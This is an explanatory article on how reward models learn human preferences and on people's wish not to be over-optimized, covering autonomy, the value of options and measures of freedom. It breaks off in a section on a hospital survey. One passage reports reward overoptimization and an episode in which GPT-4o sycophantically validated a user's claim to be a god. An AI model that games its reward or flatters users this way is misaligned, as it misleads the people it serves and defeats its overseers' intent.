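# Learning preferences for freedom from optimization when modeling human values

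## How machines learn what people want

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. A programmer can define winning for a chess program, but no comparable rule defines a good summary or a tactful reply. Instead, one algorithm learns a score from people's comparisons of examples or from their everyday behaviour, and a second algorithm tries to maximize that score.

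Most of these methods assume that people care about which outcome they get. Some people also care whether they had other options, whether they made the choice themselves, whether they may settle for less than the best, and whether someone else predicted or steered them. "Freedom from optimization" is a loose name for these wants. Optimization here means selecting actions so that the future ranks high on some measure. Economists and psychologists have measured several of these wants, but researchers still disagree about whether they are values, reactions, or disguised interests in better outcomes. Whether a learning system can represent them depends on details of the standard method.

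### Utility functions and reward models

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 50, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. For gambles, the sizes of the differences between the numbers matter too. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's rankings of gambles meet four conditions, a single utility function can reproduce all of them by ranking gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. The conditions are: the person can rank any two gambles; the rankings are never circular; no outcome is so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else; and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.

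Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. This score is called a reward, and it is closely related to utility. In a board game, the rules determine the score. Text has no such score, so Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model's writing as a decision process whose reward function is missing and has to come from data. The learned function, called a reward model, takes an output and returns one number.

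Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers usually build a model of human preferences. They take a language model that can already follow instructions and add a small layer that produces a single score for a prompt and its completion (the model's answer). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem offers a theoretical justification for such scores, but Lambert doubts that its conditions hold here, because people's preferences drift with experience and the visual layout of a set of choices can change what people pick. At best, he writes, modelling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

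### Learning from comparisons

The most common way to fit a reward model starts with pairs. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, engineers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(x chosen over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x) is the score of option x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. If x scores 2 and y scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that labellers will pick x over y about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

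Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the scores from the known picks. For each pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked x and 1.31 if the labeller picked y, so surprising picks change the scores more. Because the reward model is a neural network that computes scores from the text itself, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

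Developers vary this basic method. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and engineers split every ranking into pairs. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward model with extra information about how strongly labellers preferred an answer, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. Many developers now use a language model to compare answers. Others use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. Lambert explains that this solves the same optimization problem with fewer components.

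### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the other common method. The algorithm takes a record of what a person did and looks for a reward function that would explain it, so nobody has to compare options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring what people want from their purchases and other choices.

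It is difficult to infer what people want from their behaviour because different wants can lead to the same behaviour. A commuter who takes the coast road every morning may love the sea, hate the motorway or have a child to drop at school on the way. Skalse and Abate expect this ambiguity to be irreducible in general, although work they cite shows that combining observations from several environments can narrow it.

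The algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Most such models assume some form of noisy optimality, in which people act optimally apart from random errors. Skalse and Abate argue that in practice all behavioural models will be wrong to some degree, because a complete one would have to settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that if an algorithm learns the behavioural model and the reward together, favouring simple joint explanations, degenerate answers always remain available. One is that whatever a person does is exactly what that person wanted.

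### Noisy rationality

The behavioural model that most work relies on is the "noisily rational" or Boltzmann-rational one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to bring comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback under one formula. A person faces a set of options C and picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

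The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose any option, and when β is large they choose the best one almost every time. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley and Terry's. For the scores 2 and 1 above, reducing β to 0.5 lowers the better option's share from 73 to 62 per cent.

Kinds of feedback differ in what C contains. In a comparison, C contains the two items shown. In a demonstration, it contains every course of action the person could have taken, which the algorithm has to estimate. When someone switches off a robot, C contains "off" and "leave it running", and choosing "off" counts as evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

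Under this model, people choose better options more often, and any choice other than the best counts as an error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that standard practice uses one fixed β for all labellers and comparisons, which treats errors as uniform random noise. Real errors have patterns, so they used a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias had shaped each choice, and lowered β for suspect choices so that they counted less. On data where biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, the language models they trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained the ordinary way.

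That is an improvement where the right answer is known, as with fallacies about probability. But when a person passes over the top-scoring option, the old version attributes the choice to noise and the new one to noise or bias. Neither allows that the person may have had a reason. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the most random behaviour consistent with a satisficing agent, one whose choices come within some margin of the best on average. A wider margin means a lower β, so the formula describes someone who settles for less on purpose in the same way as someone who slips.

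*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who followed the model exactly would also need a perfect estimate of what every action is worth, because the randomness enters only after that estimate is made.

### Assumptions inside the formulas

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observed that nearly all recent work explained people's choices between two clips of behaviour by the sum of the rewards within each clip. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The summed reward favours the first clip because the car has not hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the escape.

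Their alternative scores each clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. In a grid-world task, it predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes summed reward as the most common choice, and attributes its appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it.

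The regret model does shift the focus from results to decisions. For example, it gives a low score to buying a lottery ticket, even one that wins, because buying it was a bad decision. But the rewards for outcomes still determine which decision was best, so a deliberate second-best choice still counts as a shortfall. Knox and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent when both clips start from the same state and run to their end, and chance plays no part in how actions change the state. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the models don't differ for ordinary chatbot comparisons.

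Reward models also usually leave out how an outcome came about. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the option set C appears only in the denominator, where it makes the probabilities add up to one. A given course of events therefore has the same reward whether the person picked it from fifty alternatives or had no alternative, which is a strange result for anyone who values choosing. The mathematics doesn't require this, since a designer could describe the outcome as "a week in Lisbon that I picked myself" and let the reward depend on the last four words. But the usual reward model for text takes only the prompt and the completion as input, so it has no information about the rejected alternatives or who made the choice unless the text mentions them.

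The last assumption, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding a third option does not change the odds between two others. With β = 1, adding an option z with score 0 to the example where x scores 2 and y scores 1 gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both x and y become less likely, but x remains about 2.7 times as likely as y.

Assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another stay fixed, whatever else is available, is practical because it leaves far less to learn. Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain that the assumption cuts the number of quantities to learn for M items from M! to M. For ten items, that means 10 numbers instead of more than 3.6 million. The same materials use reviewers at a scientific conference to show how people violate the assumption. A reviewer who already has two papers on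 a topic loses interest in a third, and one superb submission makes a decent one look mediocre. Treating the odds as fixed means dismissing such shifts as irrational. Splitting a ranking of nine answers into 36 separate pairs has a similar effect, since each pair enters the training data as if the other seven answers had not been available.

### Maximizing the learned score

Once the reward model exists, engineers use it to train the system that people will actually meet. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for the whole procedure, and it is now one stage of several in training a chatbot. To stop the language model from drifting too far, most implementations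 as of 2026 subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

objective = average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. Lambert shows that a perfect optimizer for this objective would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescale. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by one point, labellers would prefer the higher-scoring one 73 times in 100. With λ at 0.1, the optimized model produces it about 22,000 times as often as the other. Optimization turns a mild tendency in the data into a near-certainty in the output, and it amplifies any mistakes in the scores in the same way.

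Leaving a consideration out of a reward model can be harmless when the model is only used to predict people's choices, but serious when another system maximizes its score. Imagine that 98 of every 100 choices depend on accuracy and tone, and the other two depend on a consideration that the reward model leaves out. The omission lowers predictive accuracy by at most two percentage points, which an engineer could easily overlook. But an optimizer selects whatever raises the score, even if that sacrifices the missing consideration.

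In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person's utility as increasing in several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources. The machine is given a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the optimization settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources still supporting it could have been used to increase an attribute in the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework and finds conditions under which even a proxy that includes every attribute can rank people's worst state highest.

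These are theorems about idealized optimizers. Researchers have seen a milder pattern in trained language models, which they call overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. One early test, which Lambert reproduces, split a preference dataset in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. Training against the first model raised the scores from both for a while, but after roughly 150,000 samples the gains stopped carrying over to the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes overoptimization partly to the way hard optimization pushes a system towards unusual outputs, which are rare in the reward model's training data. The public saw a case in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot so sycophantic that it validated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

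Testing how accurately a reward model predicts preferences gives limited warning of problems that arise when a language model is trained against it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports similar training results for reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. Some of the top scorers failed to help when they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained.

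Not every flaw in a reward model leads to disaster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that overstates every true reward by the same constant. The proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no damage, however many there are. The harm depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimization favours. A want that the model omits may still be met if high-scoring behaviour happens to serve it, and is most at risk when the easiest way to raise the score is to sacrifice it.

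## The wish not to be optimized by another agent

A reward model can easily leave out a person's wish not to have another agent steer their life too closely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), called this the desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent" and considered it a nontrivial part of human morality.

In Yudkowsky's account, people steer their futures by choosing actions that lead towards what they want, and a helper steers a person's future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't predict very well or see to everything, so they leave plenty for the person to do. A far more capable helper could steer so precisely that the person's own choices no longer affected how things turned out. Yudkowsky also describes another danger, in which people trust the help so completely that they stop making an effort, as some heirs to large fortunes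 do. A helper might avoid this by hiding its help, but he rejects that solution because people want to steer their lives, not merely to believe that they do.

The essay belongs to a series about what a good life would contain once technology could meet everyone's needs. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, an index to the series, cites George Orwell's complaint that Christian writers had never managed to describe a heaven where anyone would actively want to live.

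### A gift of $250 and a gift of $1,000,000

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI wants someone, here called Ruth, to make at least $1,000,000. The AI predicts that she will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250. She earns the $999,750 and ends up with exactly $1,000,000. A different AI has a general policy of giving her $1,000,000 and leaving her to earn what she can. She earns the same $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750.

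The $250 looks like the smaller intrusion, since Ruth made 99.975% of the money herself. But it also matters how much the outcome would differ if she had acted differently, which is called counterfactual dependence. If she had done no work, we could work out what would have happened by keeping the gift fixed, or by keeping the AI's policy fixed and letting the gift change. The gift could change because an AI that can forecast her earnings would also have foreseen her idleness.

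| | AI that tops up to a target | AI that gives a flat sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's total if she works | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| Her total if she does nothing, with the gift held fixed | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| Difference her work makes | $999,750 | $999,750 |
| Her total if she does nothing, with the policy held fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Difference her work makes | $0 | $999,750 |

The two AIs leave Ruth equally in charge if we hold the gift fixed. If we hold the policy fixed instead, her work makes no difference to her total under the top-up AI, because that AI would have supplied the whole million if necessary. Under the flat gift, every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. This is why the larger gift may interfere less, even though it helps her far more.

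If Ruth earns e, she ends up with the larger of e and $1,000,000 under the top-up policy, and e + $1,000,000 under the flat one. The top-up policy therefore guarantees a minimum, and it cancels the effect of her work only while she earns less than $1,000,000. If she earned $1,200,000, the AI would add nothing, and the last $200,000 would depend entirely on her work.

The calculation also assumes a perfect forecast. Suppose instead that the AI anticipates only 80% of any change in Ruth's earnings. If she earns $100,000 less than before, the AI gives her $80,250, and she ends up $20,000 poorer. Her choices then affect her total a fifth as much as they would without the AI, so a helper can optimize someone to different degrees.

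Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right, much as they disagree about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with another box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Some philosophers advise taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Others, including Yudkowsky, advise taking only the closed box, because people who do that end up richer.

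The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky's approach with a case in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under Yudkowsky's decision theory, the person should refuse, because someone disposed to refuse would probably never have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. The same reasoning applies to Ruth, who already has her $250 and can no longer get a larger gift.

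That is a good objection to a theory of what to do once a situation is fixed. But Ruth can agree with Schwarz that she should now work hard and still dislike living under an AI that would have cancelled out the effects of a decision not to. Both sides can accept that the AI would have given more to someone it expected to be idle.

A more troublesome point, from a commenter on *Free to Optimize*, is that Ruth's choice still determines how she becomes rich under the top-up AI, though not how rich she becomes. Hard work leads to earned riches and a small gift, while idleness leads to a large gift and a life of leisure. If she values having earned her money, the top-up AI hasn't taken that away. Anyone who complains that the outcome no longer depends on them therefore has to say which part of it they mean.

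### Why someone might care

The argument for taking the wish seriously has three premises:

1. People can care about facts, and not only about their experiences.
2. One of the facts they care about is that their own choices made the difference.
3. A helper can remove that fact while improving the outcome.

If all three premises are true, a person can have a reason to object to help that leaves them better off in every other way. Ruth's case supports the third, at least for a helper that forecasts well and for the size of her fortune. The other two are claims about what people want.

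The best-known support for caring about facts is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) about a tank in which electrodes give people any experiences they like. Someone inside would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know that it wasn't happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives there, and concluded that something matters to them besides how life feels from the inside.

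Most people refuse Nozick's experience machine when asked. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71% did so in another study, which used a shorter version. But it also reports that about a third of the refusals Weijers collected ignored the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Other refusals may reflect status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are.

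In 2011, Weijers asked students whether a stranger should connect to an experience machine, using a version of the scenario meant to remove that bias, and just over 60% said yes. Users of this machine still made autonomous decisions, so the result is weaker evidence against the wish to steer one's own life than it seems. In a later version, users only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and Weijers found that the answers gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter.

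*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino, reports an experiment that doesn't involve the machine. Participants chose on behalf of other people whose beliefs didn't match the truth. In their choices, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of beliefs and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality, so about seven in ten gave the facts some weight. Another 22% cared only about beliefs.

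Philosophers mostly use the experience machine to argue about what makes a life go well, and a majority vote can't settle that. The first premise is only the much weaker claim that people have preferences about facts, and a preference-learning system is supposed to find those preferences.

The second premise needs separate support, since a person might want to be in touch with reality without wanting to change it. Nozick offers a more relevant case, the "result machine", which produces in the world any result that the person would have produced. A novel produced this way would really exist, and people would really read it. He still found such machines disturbing, because of "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he added that people want to choose actually and freely, not merely appear to. These are intuitions that plenty of people may not share.

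The desire to make the difference can also lead to strange preferences. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a drowning child who can have only one rescuer. Jacinta jumps in ahead of Abdullah, who is better placed to help, because she wants to save the child herself. In another case, Jon has a disease that may be severe or mild. The severe form would take 20 years off his life, but therapy could win back 6. The mild form would take off 3, and therapy could win back 2. His efforts would achieve more if the disease were severe, but it would be crazy for him to hope for that, since he would die 13 years sooner.

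Greaves and colleagues mainly argue that such desires are not true benevolence, and they consider whether people might want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. Jon's case shows that other things can easily outweigh the desire, but not that the desire counts for nothing, because 13 years is a lot to give up. Jon might reasonably accept a slightly slower recovery to recover by his own efforts. Yudkowsky sets a similar limit. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure. He cares about making the difference when the pursuit is part of what he values, as with building his own life.

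The desire might also be only a wish for good feelings. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, study how choosing affects welfare through emotions such as guilt, pride and anxiety. Perhaps Ruth only wants to feel proud of her money. To find out, one could ask her in advance whether she would object to an AI that secretly topped up her earnings and made her forget the conversation. If pride were all she wanted, she would have no reason to object.

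Another commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested that the wish not to be optimized evolved as protection, since most agents that tried to steer our ancestors did so for their own benefit. If so, the wish could lead people to resist even a helper with no selfish aims. But many values probably began as protection against something, and people don't usually give up a value when they learn where it came from.

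### Whether the helper's reasoning should matter

Another AI might give Ruth $1,000,000, as the flat-gift AI did, but only because it has forecast her earnings and wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She would do the same work and end up with the same total in both cases, but Yudkowsky suggests that this AI constrains her in a way the flat-gift AI didn't.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that Ruth's utility function now seems to depend on the exact algorithm the helper used to reach its decision, as well as on what the helper did and how things turned out. This is an odd preference for someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that only results matter. It also means that a well-meaning helper could do exactly the right thing and still be at fault for how it decided to do it. Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care about how an outcome comes about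 as well as the outcome itself, and that a helper has to respect such a preference even if it is inconvenient.

The commenters' simpler answer is that Ruth need only care about what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. If the AI with the exact target had expected her to earn $500,000, it would have given her $1,499,750, while the flat-gift AI would still have given her $1,000,000. The two AIs would have acted differently if she had earned a different amount, so Ruth can prefer one without caring about its inner workings. One commenter added that differences in the outcome should be proportional to differences in what she does.

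This position is better than Yudkowsky's because it makes the preference testable. An engineer could give the AI forecasts of different levels of effort and record how large a gift it chose each time. Two AIs that always responded in the same way would be equally acceptable, whatever their algorithms. But the engineer could not test the preference by looking only at what happened to Ruth, because her history is identical under the flat gift and the exact target.

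People often care about what someone would have done in cases that never arise. Philip Pettit, in *Restating the claims*, argues that love, honesty and respect all depend on this. A lover whose care would have stopped if their partner had gained weight isn't offering love, even if the partner never gains any. Respecting someone means leaving them free to do X if they prefer X and Y if they prefer Y. Pettit thinks people want this kind of security where they depend on another person's will. For example, they are glad to have the law's protection even when everyone around them is friendly.

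Pettit's account makes the commenters' answer look less strange, but it doesn't settle what a helper should do in those other cases. The top-up AI is a good example of reliable care, since it would make sure that Ruth had her million however little she worked. A parent who would pay off any debt a grown-up child ran up is reliable in the same way. But neither lets the other person's decisions have their usual consequences. The more a helper guarantees the result, the less it depends on the person, so Ruth can't have both a complete guarantee and a result that depends entirely on her. Yudkowsky suggests that the helper should improve the rules people live under, keep them stable and understandable, and otherwise leave people alone.

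### Four separate wants

Counterfactual dependence explains what Ruth might hold against the top-up AI, but people who dislike being optimized may have other complaints. At least four wants are involved, and a person can have any one of them without the rest. Imagine four travellers, each booking a hotel room:

- One traveller wants to have options. She always takes the best hotel on the list and is happy for her husband to make the booking. But she minds when the website cuts the list from fifty hotels to ten, even though she would never have stayed in any of the other forty.
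- Another wants to decide for himself. An agent could choose for him from fifty hotels, or he could choose from two, and he would end up in the same room either way. He prefers to choose, and the shorter list doesn't bother him.
- A woman travelling for work wants to be free to take less than the best. She asks an agent for any clean room near the station, and doesn't care who picks it or how many hotels there are. She is annoyed when the agent keeps searching and finds her the finest room in town for the same price.
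- The last traveller wants nobody to press or predict him. He would accept a short list, let his sister choose from it, and gladly take the best room. But he dislikes the countdown clock urging him to book, and he dislikes learning that the website forecast his booking a week ago. Neither of them changed which room he took.

Pressure and prediction can also occur separately. A countdown clock can pressure every visitor without any prediction of what they will do, and a forecast puts no pressure on anyone if nobody reveals it or acts on it.

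Ruth's top-up AI satisfies only some of these wants. It leaves her free to work or not, lets her make that decision herself and never urges her either way. But it predicts what she will do and won't let her settle for less than $1,000,000.

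## The value of options one will not take

Maya, the traveller who minded when a website cut its list from fifty hotels to ten, would have chosen the same top hotel from either list. Whether she lost anything depends on how much a menu of options is worth to the person choosing from it. Economists have several rival ways to work that out.

### Judging a menu by its best option

The standard method in economics is indirect utility, which values a menu A by its best member alone:

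V(A) = max u(x), where x ranges over the options in A

Here u(x) is how much the person values option x. Fifty hotels, ten hotels and the best hotel alone all have the same V, so on this view Maya has lost nothing. A reward model that scores only outcomes gives the same result.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, derives this formula from four conditions on how to rank menus. Under the condition that decides Maya's case, a menu that is at least as good as each of two others is also at least as good as those two combined. The best hotel alone is as good as itself and better than each of the other forty-nine. Applying the condition repeatedly makes it at least as good as all fifty together, so anyone who sides with Maya has to reject the condition.

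The formula also assumes that the person makes the final choice and always picks the best option. Foster points out that if the choice were random, a poor option would lower the value of the menu, and if an enemy made it, only the worst option would matter.

Foster uses the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering, to show what the formula leaves out. Indirect utility gives the same value to a society where engineering is the only job open to her and one where she turns down many other good jobs to become an engineer. The economist Amartya Sen calls the range of real opportunities the opportunity aspect of freedom. He distinguishes it from the process aspect, which would suffer if a village chieftain pressured Jill into a job or an official picked one for her.

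Sen's best-known example compares fasting with starving. Two people may eat equally little, but only someone who could have eaten is fasting. An option a person rejects can therefore be part of what they are doing. Removing the food would change the act, even though the person would never have eaten it.

### Counting the options

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu took the opposite approach. They wanted to measure freedom for its own sake, not as a means to good outcomes, and proposed three axioms:

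1. All menus with a single option offer the same amount of freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it counts the options: V(A) = |A|. Tea alone and juice alone, for example, offer equal freedom by the first axiom. If we add coffee to both, the third axiom makes "tea or coffee" equal to "juice or coffee". Swapping one option at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. The second axiom then puts larger menus above smaller ones.

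Measuring freedom by counting options explains Maya's complaint, since she has lost forty of them. But it also implies that a rotten apple offers as much freedom as a good one, and that forty filthy hostels would make up for losing the forty hotels. Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, has a similar weakness because it doesn't account for whether anyone wants the results.

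Foster traces the problem mainly to the first axiom. He weakens the other two, requiring only that an extra option never reduce freedom and that adding the same option to two menus never reverse their ranking. The only new rankings this allows are those that count options up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of ten, Maya would lose no freedom when the list shrinks from fifty hotels to ten. With a ceiling of one, every menu offers the same freedom. None of these rankings depends on the quality of the options, and Foster considers counting natural only for an observer who knows nothing about the person's preferences.

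Pattanaik and Xu later worked with Walter Bossert on ways to combine the number of options with their quality. One of their rules compares the best options first and uses the number of options only to break ties. This fits Maya well, because she would never accept a worse room to get a longer list but prefers the longer of two lists with the same best hotel. Foster objects that such combinations look ad hoc unless someone explains why options nobody takes should matter.

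### Allowing for several possible tastes

One explanation is that people don't always know what they will want. Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who sometimes wants dancing and sometimes wants fighting. These are the scores she would give three films in each mood:

| Film | Dancing mood | Fighting mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixed film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
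| Action film | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Foster's own method, effective freedom, ranks one menu at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's for every taste the person might turn out to have. A menu with the musical and the action film ranks above the mixed film alone, since Kamala would score 5 or 3 instead of 0. But the method can't rank the musical alone against the action film alone, because each is better in one mood.

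Sen's version is stricter because it requires a single option that is at least as good as everything on the other menu under every taste. Neither the musical nor the action film beats the mixed film in both moods, so Sen's rule doesn't rank those two menus.

Kenneth Arrow thought a useful measure of freedom should rank any two menus. He gave each taste a probability and averaged the value of the best option across tastes. If Kamala's moods are equally likely, the musical and the action film together are worth 4, while each film alone is worth 0. This method can compare any two menus, but someone must supply the probabilities and put the scores for different tastes on a common scale.

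The right method also depends on when the person has to choose. If Kamala picks a film on the night, adding the mixed film to the other two is worth nothing, because she would never watch it. If she has to book before she knows her mood and wants to avoid a terrible evening, the mixed film is the best choice, because its worst score is 0, compared with −3 for the action film and −5 for the musical. Sen designed his rule for people who have to choose before they know their tastes.

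All these methods leave open which tastes count as possible. Foster's measure counts every option that a menu can match or beat under all possible tastes. It ranks menus in the same order as indirect utility if only one taste is possible, and becomes Pattanaik and Xu's simple count if every logically possible taste is included. Counting therefore suits an observer who knows nothing about the person's tastes, while indirect utility suits one who knows them fully. As a helper learns more about someone's tastes, uncertainty about them gives it less reason to keep extra options available.

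### Two flasks and a forecast

David Kreps gave the standard model of a preference for flexibility in 1979. A person chooses a menu now and an option from it later, once they know their taste:

V(A) = Σ max u(x, s), where the sum runs over future tastes s and the maximum over options x in A

Suppose Omar is packing for a long walk and doesn't know whether he will want coffee or tea. He is equally likely to want either. The drink he wants will be worth 10 to him and the other 4.

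| What he packs | Coffee mood | Tea mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Tea only | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Kreps's formula gives totals of 14 for one flask and 20 for two. Dividing by two gives averages of 7 and 10, so the second flask is worth 3 to Omar, although he will drink from only one.

Suppose Omar knows before he leaves that he will want coffee. Coffee alone is then worth 10, the same as both flasks together, so the tea no longer has any value as insurance. If he would still give something up to have the tea with him, and it has no other use, the remaining value is intrinsic. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, also divides the value of freedom into an instrumental part based on preferences and an intrinsic part.

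Most forecasts fall between ignorance and certainty. If a helper predicts Omar's mood correctly with probability p and packs only the predicted drink, Omar gets 10p + 4(1 − p) points on average. Packing both drinks adds 6(1 − p), which is 3 points when p is 0.5, 0.6 when p is 0.9 and nothing when p is 1. Suppose the effort of carrying a second flask takes 1 point off Omar's total. A helper that considers only flexibility will leave the second flask at home once its forecasts are more than about 83% accurate. If Omar also gets half a point from simply having a choice, the right threshold is about 92%. If he gets more than 1 point from it, the helper should pack both flasks even when its forecast is perfect.

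A perfect predictor therefore removes the need for options as insurance against a change of taste. This holds only if Omar trusts the forecast, since otherwise he still has good reason to take the tea. Options can also be useful in ways that a forecast doesn't replace. A worker who will never leave her job may still use a rival's offer to win a raise, provided her employer hasn't seen the forecast. John Stuart Mill thought that making choices develops people's judgement and self-control, and a correct prediction doesn't give them that practice. These benefits are instrumental, so we have to rule them out before we call the remaining value intrinsic.

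### Why choices between menus are not enough

A researcher might hope to detect intrinsic value by watching which menus people choose. The difficulty is that a simple liking for options can look exactly like uncertainty about taste. Suppose that Omar adds juice to his list of drinks and always prefers more flasks to fewer, whatever is in them. His choices fit Kreps's model, and at least two accounts of his tastes would explain them:

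- On any given day he wants one particular drink, worth 1, and the other two are worth nothing. Added up over the three kinds of day, one flask is worth 1, two are worth 2 and three are worth 3.
- He always has a favourite worth 2, a second choice worth 1 and a last choice worth 0. On tea days the order is tea, juice, coffee; on coffee days it is coffee, tea, juice; and on juice days it is juice, coffee, tea. One flask is then worth 3, two are worth 5 and three are worth 6.

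In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini used a similar example to introduce a solution, which is to offer menus that include lotteries. If Omar has a flask of tea and a mystery flask that is equally likely to hold coffee or juice, we can offer to add a second mystery flask, equally likely to hold tea or coffee. On the first account, the addition never helps him and his total stays at 2, but on the second it improves his coffee days and his total rises from 4.5 to 5. We can tell which account is right from how much he would pay for the second mystery flask.

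Dekel and colleagues proved that choices of this kind determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes, if each taste ranks lotteries by their average utility. Their main condition is that the person doesn't care whether they can toss a coin between options already on the menu.

This powerful result identifies uncertain tastes that would explain someone's choices, but the person may not be uncertain at all. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether people have these possibilities in mind. The theorem excludes anyone who counts a coin toss between tea and coffee as one more valuable option, because that breaks its main condition. But other people who like options for their own sake may still choose as if they couldn't predict their own tastes. A learning system built on Kreps's model would then infer that a good enough forecast of those tastes could replace their options.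 To test this, researchers need cases where the extra option is obviously useless.

### A survey about hospitals

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) put such cases to 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who each need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans cover different hospitals, and each hospital has percentage scores for staff and comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and, all things considered, which man had the better plan.

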